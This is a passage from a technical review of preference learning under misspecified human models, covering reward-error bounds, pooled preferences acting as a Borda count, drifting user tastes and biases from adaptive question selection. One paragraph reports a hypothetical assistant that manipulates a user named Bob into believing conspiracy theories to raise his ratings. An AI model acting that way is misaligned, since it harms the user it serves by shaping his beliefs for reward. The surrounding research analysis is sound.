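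The construction adds narrow spikes of probability at exactly the actions in the data set. The spikes contain almost no total probability, so the person's behaviour hardly differs from the model, but they make the observed actions look typical of a very different reward. Hong and colleagues regard this as unlikely in practice, because someone has to design the person's behaviour after seeing the data. A fresh sample from the same person would almost always miss the spikes. Such spikes are also impossible in a comparison with only two possible answers.

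The positive result assumes that a unique reward fits the person's behaviour best, and that both the person's policy and the learner's model are strongly log-concave. Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of an action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount c. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the error in the human model, measured as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence at the true reward.

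With unlimited data, a short argument gives the same bound for a Bradley-Terry learner. Write w̃ for the pseudo-true value and D for the average divergence, as before. If D curves upwards by at least c in every direction, then

(c/2) × ‖w̃ − w*‖² ≤ D(w*) − D(w̃) ≤ D(w*)

The first step holds because D rises at least that fast from its lowest point, and the second because a divergence is never negative. Only the learner's model needs the right curvature, and only on average over the questions. Averaging matters because a single comparison has no curvature in directions that its feature difference leaves out, while a varied pool of questions has curvature in those directions too.

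The earlier examples show how much the bound is worth:

| Case | Real error in the weight | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| User who skims long replies (w₁) | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Missing brevity (helpfulness weight) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Error-free user in the counterexample, N = 20 (w₁) | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The bound is informative for the user who skims but useless for the error-free user, because it allows an error in w₁ of 1 or more, and the error can't exceed 1. Never making a mistake is a very large departure from the model when measured by divergence, even though it may sound like a mild one.

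The missing-brevity case shows that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the estimated weight, even under a linear bound. The bound limits the squared error, so halving the error in the weight requires a human model four times as accurate. If the learner were given the true helpfulness weight of 0.5, its predictions for pairs with a given difference in helpfulness would be off by only about six percentage points on average, but that is enough to move its estimate to 0.2.

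Hong and colleagues tested the relationship between model error and reward error with simulated people in three small gridworlds, where the learner inferred the value of reaching a goal. Some people underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction, and others gave too little weight to the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, the learner inferred the pad's position from pilots who misjudged their engines or had not finished training. In all these tests, the reward error was small when the model error was small, and grew at most in proportion to it.

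They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The reward error fell as the researchers gradually mixed this program into the learner's model in place of a near-optimal pilot.

The evidence is limited because each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, so the learner had no second attribute to credit by mistake. With the human data, each change also moved the model directly towards the imitation that served as the truth, whereas a real designer doesn't know which changes will bring the model closer to the truth.

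Hong and colleagues conclude that refining the human model will steadily improve the inferred reward, but they prove only that an upper bound on the error falls, and the error itself may not. In the earlier example, the user's deviations on small and large contrasts happen to cancel, so the learner finds the right weights. A human model that corrected only one of those deviations would diverge less from the user but produce a larger error in the weights.

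### Why the results are compatible

Skalse and Abate ask what a learner can guarantee when the reward might be any function, so that two very different rewards may produce the same behaviour. Strong log-concavity rules out such pairs, because it requires every change in the parameters to affect behaviour noticeably. Hong and colleagues also cap the size of rewards. In the example with the middle stop, a cap on x means the distortion of 0.01x shrinks as the discount rates get closer.

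With that cap, they prove that the error in the human model is at most proportional to the mistake in the discount rate, but the constant can be very large. With the gridworlds' five actions and a maximum reward of 3, assuming a discount of 0.97 instead of 0.98 gives a limit of 500, whereas a model that predicted every action with equal probability would have an error of at most 1.6.

Skalse and Abate object that the assumptions often fail. Several rewards usually fit the same behaviour equally well, and strong log-concavity is hard to check. Hong and colleagues themselves give a counterexample to log-concavity, a three-by-three grid where going up is best if the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the point about uniqueness by recounting Abbeel and Ng's finding that a learner can imitate an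 expert by matching how often each feature occurs, even though the match does not determine a unique set of weights.

Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error as the distance between parameters, because a reward function with tiny values and its negative are close together but lead to opposite behaviour.

These objections are serious for a robot that infers motives from long sequences of actions, but less so for an assistant that compares replies on a few attributes. A single comparison involves no discounting, varied questions make the best-fitting weights unique, and fixing the length of the weight vector rules out the tiny rewards. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward remains among those allowed, a condition that a missing attribute violates.

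Neither paper settles how to obtain an accurate human model. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observing a person's behaviour and preferring simple explanations are not enough to learn both the person's reward and how they act on it. How a person acts on their reward may also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modelling people's mistakes assumed a fixed policy, and it tries to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning what to do.

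*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the researchers already know the reward. Ghosal and colleagues used such tasks to fit a single coefficient, but a program could learn the whole mapping from behaviour to reward, without anyone writing down a model of human error. This works only if people pursue an assigned goal the same way they pursue their own.

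## What if there is no single fixed preference to find?

Each error described so far was a difference between the learner's estimate and the weights that one person held throughout. When a learner fits one set of weights to several people's answers, there is no single true set to compare the estimate with. When one user's tastes change, that user has true weights at any given time, but they change too.

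### Several people, one set of weights

Aouad and colleagues give a small example of the first problem. People choose between an option and doing nothing, which everyone values at 0. The option is worth 1 to 70% of them and −4 to the other 30%, so its average utility is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. Each person answers exactly as the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 predicts. The share of comparisons that the option wins is

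0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−4) ≈ 0.517

A learner that assumes one shared utility estimates the option's utility, relative to doing nothing, as log(0.517/0.483) ≈ 0.07. After 10,000 answers, the posterior standard deviation is 0.02, so almost all of the posterior probability is on the option being better than doing nothing.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. Someone who values the option at −4 already rejects it 98% of the time, so a stronger objection hardly changes their answers. Even if the 30% valued it at −1,000, the option would still win 51% of comparisons.

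With several attributes, Aouad and colleagues show which people lose influence. Let w be one user's weights, with β absorbed into their length, and let v be the weights that the learner fits to everyone. As before, the fit settles where the weighted prediction errors cancel:

average over questions of σ(v·d) d = average over users and questions of σ(w·d) d

If the feature differences are normally distributed with mean zero, Stein's lemma simplifies both sides, as it did for a single user with an unknown link function, and leaves

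v ∝ average over users of s(w) w

where s(w) is the average slope of σ at w·d over the questions.

The fit is therefore a weighted average of the users' preferences. The slope of σ equals p(1 − p), where p is the user's probability of picking the first option, so s(w) measures how unpredictable that user's answers are. s(w) is 0.25 for an indifferent user and falls towards zero as preferences get stronger.

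Suppose half the users have weights (5, 0) on helpfulness and humour, the other half have (0, 1), and the differences between responses on these two features are uncorrelated with variance 1. Under the average weights, (2.5, 0.5), one point of helpfulness is worth five points of humour. But s is about 0.075 for the first group and 0.207 for the second, so under the fitted weights one point of helpfulness is worth only about 1.8 points of humour.

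When differences are normally distributed, the people who care most strongly have a capped influence on the fit. As a user's weights grow, s(w) shrinks in inverse proportion to their length, so the product s(w)w levels off instead of vanishing. If the first half cared more and more about helpfulness, the fitted trade-off would approach 1.9 points but never exceed it. Aouad and colleagues say that the fit ignores such people in the limit, which overstates the effect in this case.

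The discount also applies to careful people, whose choices look the same as those of people with strong preferences.

The bias can persist even when people differ symmetrically around the average. If half the users have weights (2, −1) on helpfulness and humour and half have (0, 1), the average is (1, 0), which gives humour no weight, but the fit gives humour almost a quarter of the weight it gives helpfulness.

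To measure the effect on more realistic preferences, Aouad and colleagues had a language model play 200 survey respondents and judge 43,834 pairs of chatbot replies. The standard fit was about 63° away from the average weights and disagreed with them on about 12% of pairs, compared with 41° and 8% for the sign estimator, the researchers' alternative. Part of the 63° may be ordinary sampling error, since there were 2,880 weights to fit. But when the researchers made the respondents' tastes about three and a half times as varied, the standard fit's angle rose to 74° and its disagreement rate to 18%, as the formula predicts.

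### A vote by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the same kind of fit as an election. Suppose the learner gives every option its own utility, û, and asks about all pairs equally often. At the best fit, each option a satisfies

sum over b of σ(û(a) − û(b)) = sum over b of P(a beats b)

The left side rises with û(a), so the learner ranks options by their average win rate against the others, which is a well-known voting rule called the Borda count. This result holds however people answer. The reweighting formula requires normally distributed differences, but it also gives the trade-offs between attributes.

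A Borda count depends on which options are in the pool. Suppose 60% of people rank three replies A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%, so the learner ranks B first. If the designer removes C, the learner ranks A first.

Borda counts also favour compromises. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated one person who likes coffee iced and another who likes it hot, and trained a single model on both people's choices. The model learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys but each prefers to the other's favourite, so it wins many comparisons. In a version with language models, one simulated annotator favoured short sentences and the other long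 ones, and the trained model often wrote medium-length ones.

The hidden difference can also be in the instructions annotators receive. In one public dataset, annotators judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on this data with prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52% of prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both.

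A Borda count can be a bad way to combine preferences, depending on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose mostly wealthy users would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Combining these users' preferences by Borda count leads the assistant to hide the grants, although a few students need them badly. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving extreme preferences full weight can be dangerous.

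The ranking learned from pooled comparisons provably matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across options, apart from some unusual distributions. Without such an assumption, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. Other data, such as response times, can help. In simulations in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), the error of a pooled Bradley-Terry fit levelled off above zero, while an estimator that also used response times avoided this bias.

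### One person who changes

An assistant with a single user can have a similar problem. Suppose its user has weights (0.8, 0.2) for the first 500 answers and then comes to want mostly jokes, with weights (0.2, 0.8). The learner knows that β = 1, asks only questions with feature difference (1, −1), and gives every answer equal weight. For small utility differences, its estimate is close to an average over the whole history:

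w ≈ (n_old × w_old + n_new × w_new) / (n_old + n_new)

The estimate is halfway to the new preference when n_new = n_old, so the more answers the assistant collected before the preference changed, the more new answers it needs to get that far. In the example, w₁ is still 0.70 after 100 new answers. It reaches 0.50 after 500 and 0.26 after 4,500. At the halfway point the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.03, so it is tightly concentrated around an even split that this user never held.

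One remedy is a forgetting factor, γ, slightly below 1. With each new answer, the learner multiplies the log-likelihood of every earlier answer by γ, so an answer that is k questions old counts γᵏ as much as the latest. (A sliding window, which drops everything older than some limit, is a blunter version.) The price is variance. The weights add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), so the learner never has more than a limited amount of evidence, and its estimate keeps fluctuating even if the user never changes:

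| Forgetting factor | New answers needed to move halfway, after 500 old ones | Typical random error in w₁ that remains if tastes are stable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 500 | None in the long run |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.07 |
| 0.98 | 34 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.17 |

If tastes drift steadily, the learner has to balance this random error against lag. Suppose w₁ falls by 0.001 with every answer. A memory of N = 1/(1 − γ) answers leaves the estimate about 0.001 × N behind, while its random error shrinks like 1/√N. The best compromise is a memory of about 64 answers, or γ ≈ 0.984, which gives a typical error of about 0.11. Asking more questions doesn't reduce this error if the drift per answer stays the same.

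*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) applies a forgetting factor to language-model training. It splits the error into a learning term, from limited data, and a tracking term, from the change in preferences. Its upper bound on the lost reward falls like n^(−1/4), where n is the number of answers, compared with n^(−1/2) in earlier work on fixed preferences. The bound is proportional to the square root of the total drift, so it shrinks only if drift accumulates more slowly than √n. It therefore doesn't shrink for a user whose preferences change at a steady rate per answer.

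In one experiment, Son and colleagues labelled training pairs with one reward model before a certain date and another after it, then tested how well the trained model agreed with the second. Standard training did worst when the switch came late and affected most pairs. In those cases, forgetting improved accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points. Forgetting made little difference when the two reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, and it did no harm when preferences stayed the same. On another dataset, they set the forgetting factor using the known date of the switch. A designer with real users could not do this.

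Random-walk models instead build change into the prior. Before each question, the learner assumes that the weights may have moved by a small random step, so it widens its posterior slightly and then updates as usual. Fahrmeir and Tutz used such a model for sports results in 1994. The Glicko player-rating system relies on Bayesian updates of a changing Bradley-Terry model, according to *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023).

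For the user above, a random walk with a standard deviation of 0.01 per step behaves much like a forgetting factor of 0.99. The posterior's standard deviation falls to about 0.10 and stays there, which is correct if the user's tastes drift that way. After a sudden jump from 0.8 to 0.2, the learner's estimate is about six standard deviations from the true value, but it recovers within a few hundred answers, however long the earlier history was. A designer can also let some weights change faster than others, which a single forgetting factor doesn't allow.

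These models still assume the logistic curve. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) seeks guarantees for changing scores when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. The system in *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026), which learns which aspects of product reviews a shopper cares about, takes another practical precaution by keeping every estimated weight from falling below a small minimum, so no interest can reach zero.

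### Users who are still learning what they like

Someone trying a new kind of music may give inconsistent answers because they are finding out what they enjoy. Their underlying preference can be fixed even though their answers change.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, tested what happens when the learner gets this wrong. A simulated demonstrator moved around a five-by-five grid with a hole and two goals, each worth between 0 and 4. That gave 25 possible reward functions, each with a prior probability of 4%. Some demonstrators chose noisily but consistently from the start, as a Boltzmann-rational person would. Others began with no knowledge of the rewards and improved by trial and error. The researchers ran 150 simulations for each mismatch between demonstrator and model:

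| Demonstrator | The learner's model | Average belief in the true reward after 181 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Improving | Consistent from the start | Barely above 4% |
| Consistent from the start | Improving | Barely above 4% |

An average near 4% could mean that the posterior hardly moved or that it was usually concentrated on a wrong reward. Early demonstrations misled the learner most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording their demonstrations.

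The model of learning did not have to be exact. In a related test, the demonstrator's learning rule had a setting between 0 and 1 that controlled how it passed credit back to earlier actions. When the true setting was 0.5, the belief in the true reward reached at least 20% for any assumed setting from 0 to 0.8.

Watching someone learn can reveal more about their preferences than watching an expert. Giles and Chan describe two buttons that each deliver an apple or a banana with equal probability. An expert knows that the choice of button makes no difference, so their presses don't reveal which fruit they prefer. A novice who tends to press the same button again after getting an apple and switch after getting a banana shows that they prefer apples.

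How much a learner can recover depends on how the user learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* compares two kinds of user. One is a no-regret user, whose average regret, or shortfall from always taking the best option, shrinks to zero. An observer can identify good options by assuming that the user's latest choice is the best one, and this rule's total regret exceeds the user's by at most a constant. The observer is not guaranteed to learn anything more. For example, a diner who always orders the same dish has no regret whether they love it and dislike the rest or like every dish equally.

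A Boltzmann-rational user keeps choosing inferior options at a rate that depends on how good they are. If the user's estimates of the rewards converge to the truth fast enough, the observer can recover every difference in reward from the long-run frequencies:

reward of a − reward of b ≈ (1/β) × log(frequency of a / frequency of b)

With β = 1, someone who picks thrillers twice as often as comedies values them about 0.69 more. To infer this, the observer needs to know β, and the user has to keep trying every option often enough. The share of early mistakes in the record shrinks toward zero, so weighting all choices equally works here in the long run, though not for a user whose tastes keep drifting.

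The posterior can still be overconfident. Suppose a user with true weights (w₁, w₂) = (0.8, 0.2) at first answers as if w₁ were 0.2, and the gap from 0.8 shrinks as 1/√t, where t is the number of answers. The learner's estimate converges to 0.8, but the bias left by the early answers shrinks only as fast as the posterior narrows. In the long run, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 79% of the time.

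The negative result about no-regret users assumes that the observer doesn't know how they learn. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, prove that an observer who knows the user's learning method and the value of the best option can sometimes recover the rewards of all the options. Their methods work for users who abandon worse options sooner, because the timing shows how much worse each option is. They fail for a user who tries everything at random for a fixed period and then settles on the apparent best. The error in an option's estimated reward also can't shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times the user tried it, so the estimate stays imprecise if the user explores little.

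### When "true preference" is still well defined

If a user is still discovering their own stable tastes, the true preference is the one they would settle on with enough experience. Each member of a group can also have a definite preference, and a learner that knows who gave each answer can fit these preferences separately. The group has a single preference only once someone has chosen a rule for combining its members' preferences. Average utility is one rule, but it requires comparing how strongly different people feel, which can't be done from their choices alone.

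*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no single way of acting is best according to every preference the person might come to have. If one way of acting is best under all of them, changes in preference don't affect what the assistant should do. Otherwise, someone must decide which preferences count. In the paper's example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Even a perfect estimate of both preferences would not settle which one the assistant should follow.

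A forgetting factor implicitly favours a user's present preferences over earlier ones. That seems reasonable for a user who now prefers jokes, but less so if the assistant can influence what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. An assistant that plans more than two steps ahead to maximise the ratings he gives at each step will therefore lead him to believe the theories, and tracking his current preferences more accurately does not remove this incentive. Always using his initial preferences would protect Bob, but it would commit the assistant to showing conspiracy theories to someone who already believed them.

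Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the assistant often does nothing. They also show that retelling Bob's story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome, so a mathematical description of his preferences and how they change may not be enough to determine the right rule.

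## Does choosing the questions cleverly shrink the error or enlarge it?

Most of the learners discussed so far drew their questions at random from a fixed pool. Designers often let the program choose each question based on its current belief instead, so users have fewer to answer. The belief still settles on the same weights if the model is correct, but if the model is wrong, choosing questions this way can change those weights, for better or worse.

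### Two rules for choosing a question

The usual rule is to ask the question with the greatest expected information gain, meaning the largest expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the weights. For a comparison, this is

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

The averages run over the learner's current belief, and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures how uncertain an answer with probability p is. The first term is the learner's total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the part due to noise in the user's answers, which would remain even if the learner knew the weights.

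The earlier two-candidate learner has equal belief in weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The gain is 0.043 for a pair with feature difference (1, −1), where the candidates predict 65% and 35%, and 0.285 for a pair with feature difference (3, −3), where they predict 86% and 14%.

Oh and colleagues use a simpler rule, often called volume removal. The learner picks the question whose answer it can predict least well, which is the one where its current belief makes the two answers closest to equally likely. If the learner assumes an error-free user, each answer rules out about half of the remaining belief, as in binary search.

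With a finite coefficient, the even-split rule can give a useless question a perfect score. In the example, (1, −1) and (3, −3) are both perfect even splits, but so is a pair of identical replies, from which the learner would learn nothing. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) cites earlier work in which information gain led to faster learning and easier questions than volume removal.

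### Why the choice of questions moves the limit

Let ξₖ be the share of the learner's questions that are of kind k, qₖ the user's real probability of picking the first reply in such a question, and pₖ(w) the model's prediction. The average divergence, whose lowest point is the pseudo-true value, is

D(w) = Σₖ ξₖ × D(qₖ‖pₖ(w))

If the model is correct, every term is zero at the true weights, so changing the shares doesn't move the overall lowest point as long as the questions stay varied. If the model is wrong, the terms can have their lowest points in different places, and the overall lowest point then depends on the shares.

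The user who skims long replies, for example, has a true w₁ of 0.80. This user answers small contrasts, (1, −1), as the model predicts, but large ones, (3, −3), less reliably.

| Share of large contrasts | Where w₁ settles (truth: 0.80) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.68 |

Once the belief is narrow, a large contrast is at least twice as informative under the model as a small one, whatever the value of w₁. A learner that maximises information gain therefore asks only about large contrasts, and its estimate ends at 0.68. An even-split learner chooses small contrasts because their answers are harder to predict, and its estimate ends at the true value. This result depends on which questions the user happens to answer as the model predicts. If the user had answered the large contrasts as predicted but made more mistakes than predicted on the small ones, only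 the learner that maximises information gain would have found the right weights.

### When adaptive questions did worse than random ones

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied the problem with simulations. They say that active learning bias occurs when a model trained on adaptively chosen questions predicts worse, on the questions that matter, than the best-fitting model of its class. Their measure is

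bias = (expected loss after adaptive questions) / (expected loss of the best-fitting model) − 1

The loss is the log-loss averaged over a target distribution of questions. The benchmark is the pseudo-true value for that distribution, which may itself describe the user inaccurately.

The first tests used regression, with a learner that fitted a straight line to a quadratic relationship. Its predictions were worse with adaptive questions than with random ones. Learners that allowed for curvature learned faster from adaptive questions and reached the same accuracy with either method. To see why adaptive questions can make a straight-line fit worse, suppose the truth is y = x² for x between 0 and 1. The most informative places to measure a line are its two ends, and the line through those points is y = x. The best line for the whole range is y = x − 1/6, which has one sixth the mean squared error.

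In linear regression, the best questions don't depend on the answers, so every learner with the same model and prior asked the same ones. These unrepresentative questions still produced more bias when the model was more misspecified. The researchers had expected badly misspecified learners to choose worse questions, but that can't explain the increase here.

For preferences, Sloman and colleagues generated 200 gambles, each offering a gain G with probability p and a loss L otherwise. A simulated user chose between each gamble and no change. The learner assumed expected utility theory, with one unknown parameter α between 0 and 1:

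value of the gamble = p × G^α − (1 − p) × L^α

The users instead followed cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains. Both models used a logistic curve with the same sensitivity, which plays the role of β. In 1,000 simulations of 100 updates each, adaptive questions gave systematically higher loss than random ones. When the users did follow expected utility theory, adaptive questions learned faster and caused no bias.

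The learner's estimate of α can depend on which gambles it asks about. Suppose a user values money in proportion to the amount (α = 1) but feels losses twice as strongly as gains. Offered an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10, this user is indifferent and accepts half the time, which the learner's formula can match only with α = 0. Offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $20, the user almost always refuses, which fits α = 1 best. If the learner asks about both gambles equally often, its estimate settles at about 0.62.

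Assuming more noise reduced the bias. In the regression experiments, a tenfold increase in the assumed noise removed it almost entirely, even when the researchers kept the questions chosen under the lower noise level. In the preference experiments, setting the assumed sensitivity to 0.1 instead of the true 1 also reduced the bias.

This doesn't show that the estimates themselves improved. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, a prediction that misses by e adds e²/(2σ²) to the log-loss, so making the assumed σ ten times larger divides this term by a hundred even if the fitted line is just as wrong. Assuming too much noise can also distort the weights in the long run, as the earlier examples with a fixed sum showed.

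### When adaptive questions helped

The simulations by Oh and colleagues gave the opposite result after 100 questions. These are the misprediction rates for the standard update when the learner chose its questions by the even-split rule:

| Task | User's real coefficient | After 10 answers | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | infinite | 5.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Assistant | 5 | 5.8% | 5.3% | 2.4% |
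| Summary | infinite | 24.9% | 25.6% | 3.1% |
| Summary | 5 | 24.3% | 25.7% | 6.4% |

With random questions, the rates for error-free users after 100 answers were 6.1% and 13.7%. Choosing the questions therefore removed most of this error without changing the update rule.

The benefit of active questions came late. On the summary task, after 20 answers from error-free users, the error was 25.6% with active questions and 15.7% with random ones. In a separate comparison, replies were written for the weights each method had estimated after ten answers, and the replies based on active questions won only 47.6% of the time against those based on random questions. A user who stops after 20 questions could be worse off with active questions than with random ones.

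The weakness of the even-split rule may be one reason for the poor start. If the rule used the same low coefficient as the update, it would have favoured pairs of summaries that hardly differed. Oh and colleagues did not test this.

### Why the studies may disagree

The two studies differ in several ways, so any explanation for their different results is a hypothesis. The most plausible one is that the effect of choosing questions cleverly depends on which part of the model is wrong. Oh and colleagues' learner modeled only the noise incorrectly, while Sloman and colleagues' learner incorrectly modeled what people value.

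Once its belief is narrow, an even-split learner mostly asks about pairs that are ties under its estimate. If the estimate gives helpfulness too much weight, these pairs are not ties for the user, who will pick the funnier reply more than half the time. The answers then move the estimate towards the truth on average. This holds at any noise level, as long as the user picks the better reply more often than not and the pool contains pairs that are nearly tied under the user's true weights. The pools contained such pairs in the tests because Oh and colleagues chose users for whom a small change in weights would change the preferred reply to many questions.

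Near-ties are poor questions to ask if the user has a systematic bias. When two replies are equally good, even a slight preference for long replies decides the answer, so the estimate shifts until it includes the bias. The loss-averse user above, for example, is indifferent to a gamble that is attractive under expected utility theory.

A third study fits this account. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of people to judge comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' replies. They measured regret relative to a model of human preferences, in thousandths, and averaged it over 17 judges and 15 labelling budgets. Regret was 8.86 before any new labels. Random questions reduced it to 4.88, and D-optimal design, which maximises overall information about the weights,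 reduced it to 2.45. Entropy selection, which favours the comparisons with the least predictable answers, raised it to 13.42. Choosing questions can therefore help even when answers are biased, but every method in this study also fitted the judge's bias explicitly, which the learners in the other two studies could not do.

The selection rule is a second possible explanation. Sloman and colleagues chose questions to maximise information gain, and the example of the skimming user shows that this rule and the even-split rule can lead to different limits for the same person.

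The measures of error also differ. A misprediction rate depends only on which reply the estimated weights rank higher, whereas log-loss also penalises a wrong probability. When the target is half small and half large contrasts, a learner that asks the skimming user only about small contrasts finds the true weights, but its log-loss is about 3% higher than that of the best-fitting model. By Sloman and colleagues' definition, this learner has active learning bias. Running both selection rules on the same users, with errors in noise and in values, would distinguish between these explanations.

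### When the belief and the questions reinforce each other

An adaptive learner's belief determines its questions, and the answers then shape its belief. The error-free user from the counterexample, with a true w₁ of 0.10, shows how much this can matter. The learner is the same, and the pool again has 19 copies of the common question, about helpfulness alone, and one rare question, which sets helpfulness against humour. If the learner may repeat questions, its estimate of w₁ settles here:

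| How the learner chooses | Rare question scaled to length one | Rare question at full length |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the pool | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Most even split | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Most information | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Information gain always favours the rare question, and its answers push w₁ down to zero. This is wrong, but much closer than 1.00.

The even-split rule works well when the rare question has length one. When the learner's estimate is above 0.11, it asks the rare question, which lowers the estimate, and when the estimate is below 0.11, it asks the common one, which raises it. The estimate ends up close to 0.10 partly by luck, since any user with a w₁ between 0 and 0.2 would give the same answers.

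At full length, the even-split learner never asks the rare question. From an even prior, it predicts the answer to the common question with 62% confidence and the answer to the rare one with 74%, so it asks the common one. The user picks the more helpful reply, which raises the estimate of w₁ and makes the rare question look even more predictable. The learner ends up 98% sure of its predicted answer to the rare question, although this user would always give the opposite answer.

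*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) gives the general form of such a limit. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given its belief, and its belief is the best fit, by Kullback-Leibler divergence, to the data its own actions generate. The trap has both properties because weights of (1, 0) best fit the answers to the common question, and a learner that believes those weights finds that the common question gives the most even split. The better-known self-confirming equilibrium is the special case in which the agent's model is correctly specified.

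The belief may also never settle. Suppose the even-split learner, with the rare question at length one, considers only two values of w₁, 0.05 and 0.5. Each answer to the common question multiplies the odds that w₁ is 0.5 by 1.21, and each answer to the rare one multiplies them by 0.75. The learner asks the common question when its probability for 0.5 is below about 13%, and the rare one when it is above. That probability therefore keeps moving between about 10% and 16%, although the user is perfectly consistent.

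Economists have known of this possibility since Nyarko's *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (1991). According to Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021), little is known about when beliefs converge if a misspecified agent's actions affect what it observes. They prove convergence for some models with continuous states and actions when a single number can summarise the belief.

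A similar loop occurs in Bayesian optimisation, where a program searches for the highest point of an unknown function. Li and Luo (2026) point out in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* that the program tends to measure near its current best guess and can become overconfident in the region that guides its next measurements.

A faulty starting belief is easier to correct. In the robot experiments of Merker and colleagues, demonstrations gave the robot a misleading belief about features the teacher had neglected, and the robot had to use its early questions to correct it. Flattening the belief about those features led the robot to ask about them from the start. In simulation, this improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

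### Remedies

Sloman and colleagues suggest adding exploratory questions that the current belief would not select. How well this works depends on where the extra questions come from. Random draws from the pool cannot get the even-split learner out of the trap, because only one in 20 is the rare question. Random questions drawn equally from the two kinds can, once they make up more than about 27% of the total, and the estimate then settles near 0.17.

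Another approach weights each answer by how often its question occurs in the target pool, divided by how often the learner asks it. If a learner asks the skimming user large contrasts 90% of the time but the target share is 50%, each answer to a small contrast counts five times and each answer to a large one 0.56 times. The limit returns to 0.70, as with random questions, but not to the true 0.80. The method also requires every question to have some chance of being asked, a condition the trapped learner doesn't meet.

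In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) developed weights of this kind for finite pools of questions. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) explains that most earlier corrections assumed an endless stream of questions or let the learner repeat them. It also gives reason to doubt the value of such weights in deep learning.

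Newer methods change the selection rule itself. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, start by splitting the prediction error. If f is the truth, f̄ the best-fitting model and f̂ the learner's current fit, then

average of (f̂ − f)² = average of (f̄ − f)² + average of (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 × average of (f̄ − f)(f̂ − f̄)

More data cannot reduce the first term. The last term is negative when the learner's estimation error offsets the model's misfit. Their rule multiplies information gain by two factors. One favors questions that make the sample resemble the target distribution, and the other favors questions on which the learner disagrees with a second model, trained to fit the same answers while differing from the learner. With misspecified models, the rule led to the best predictions in all three tasks: fitting a curve, locating sound sources and timing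 blood samples. In the last two, its questions were less representative of the target distribution than any other method's, so matching that distribution can't fully explain the better predictions.

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, observe that an adaptive learner uses its model both to choose questions and to interpret the answers. They replace the likelihood in both steps with a loss that gives less influence to surprising observations. In one example with corrupted measurements, their method found two signal sources that the standard method missed. The loss they mainly use needs continuous measurements, so a learner that compares pairs of replies would need a different loss.

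Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, choose questions that remain informative under the worst distortion of the model that an adversary can make within a set limit. The matching update is tempered, meaning that it raises the likelihood to a power α below one. Tempering alone doesn't change the value the estimate converges to, but here α also affects which questions the learner asks. The designer must set α before seeing any answers, and as it approaches zero, so does the value the method assigns to every question.

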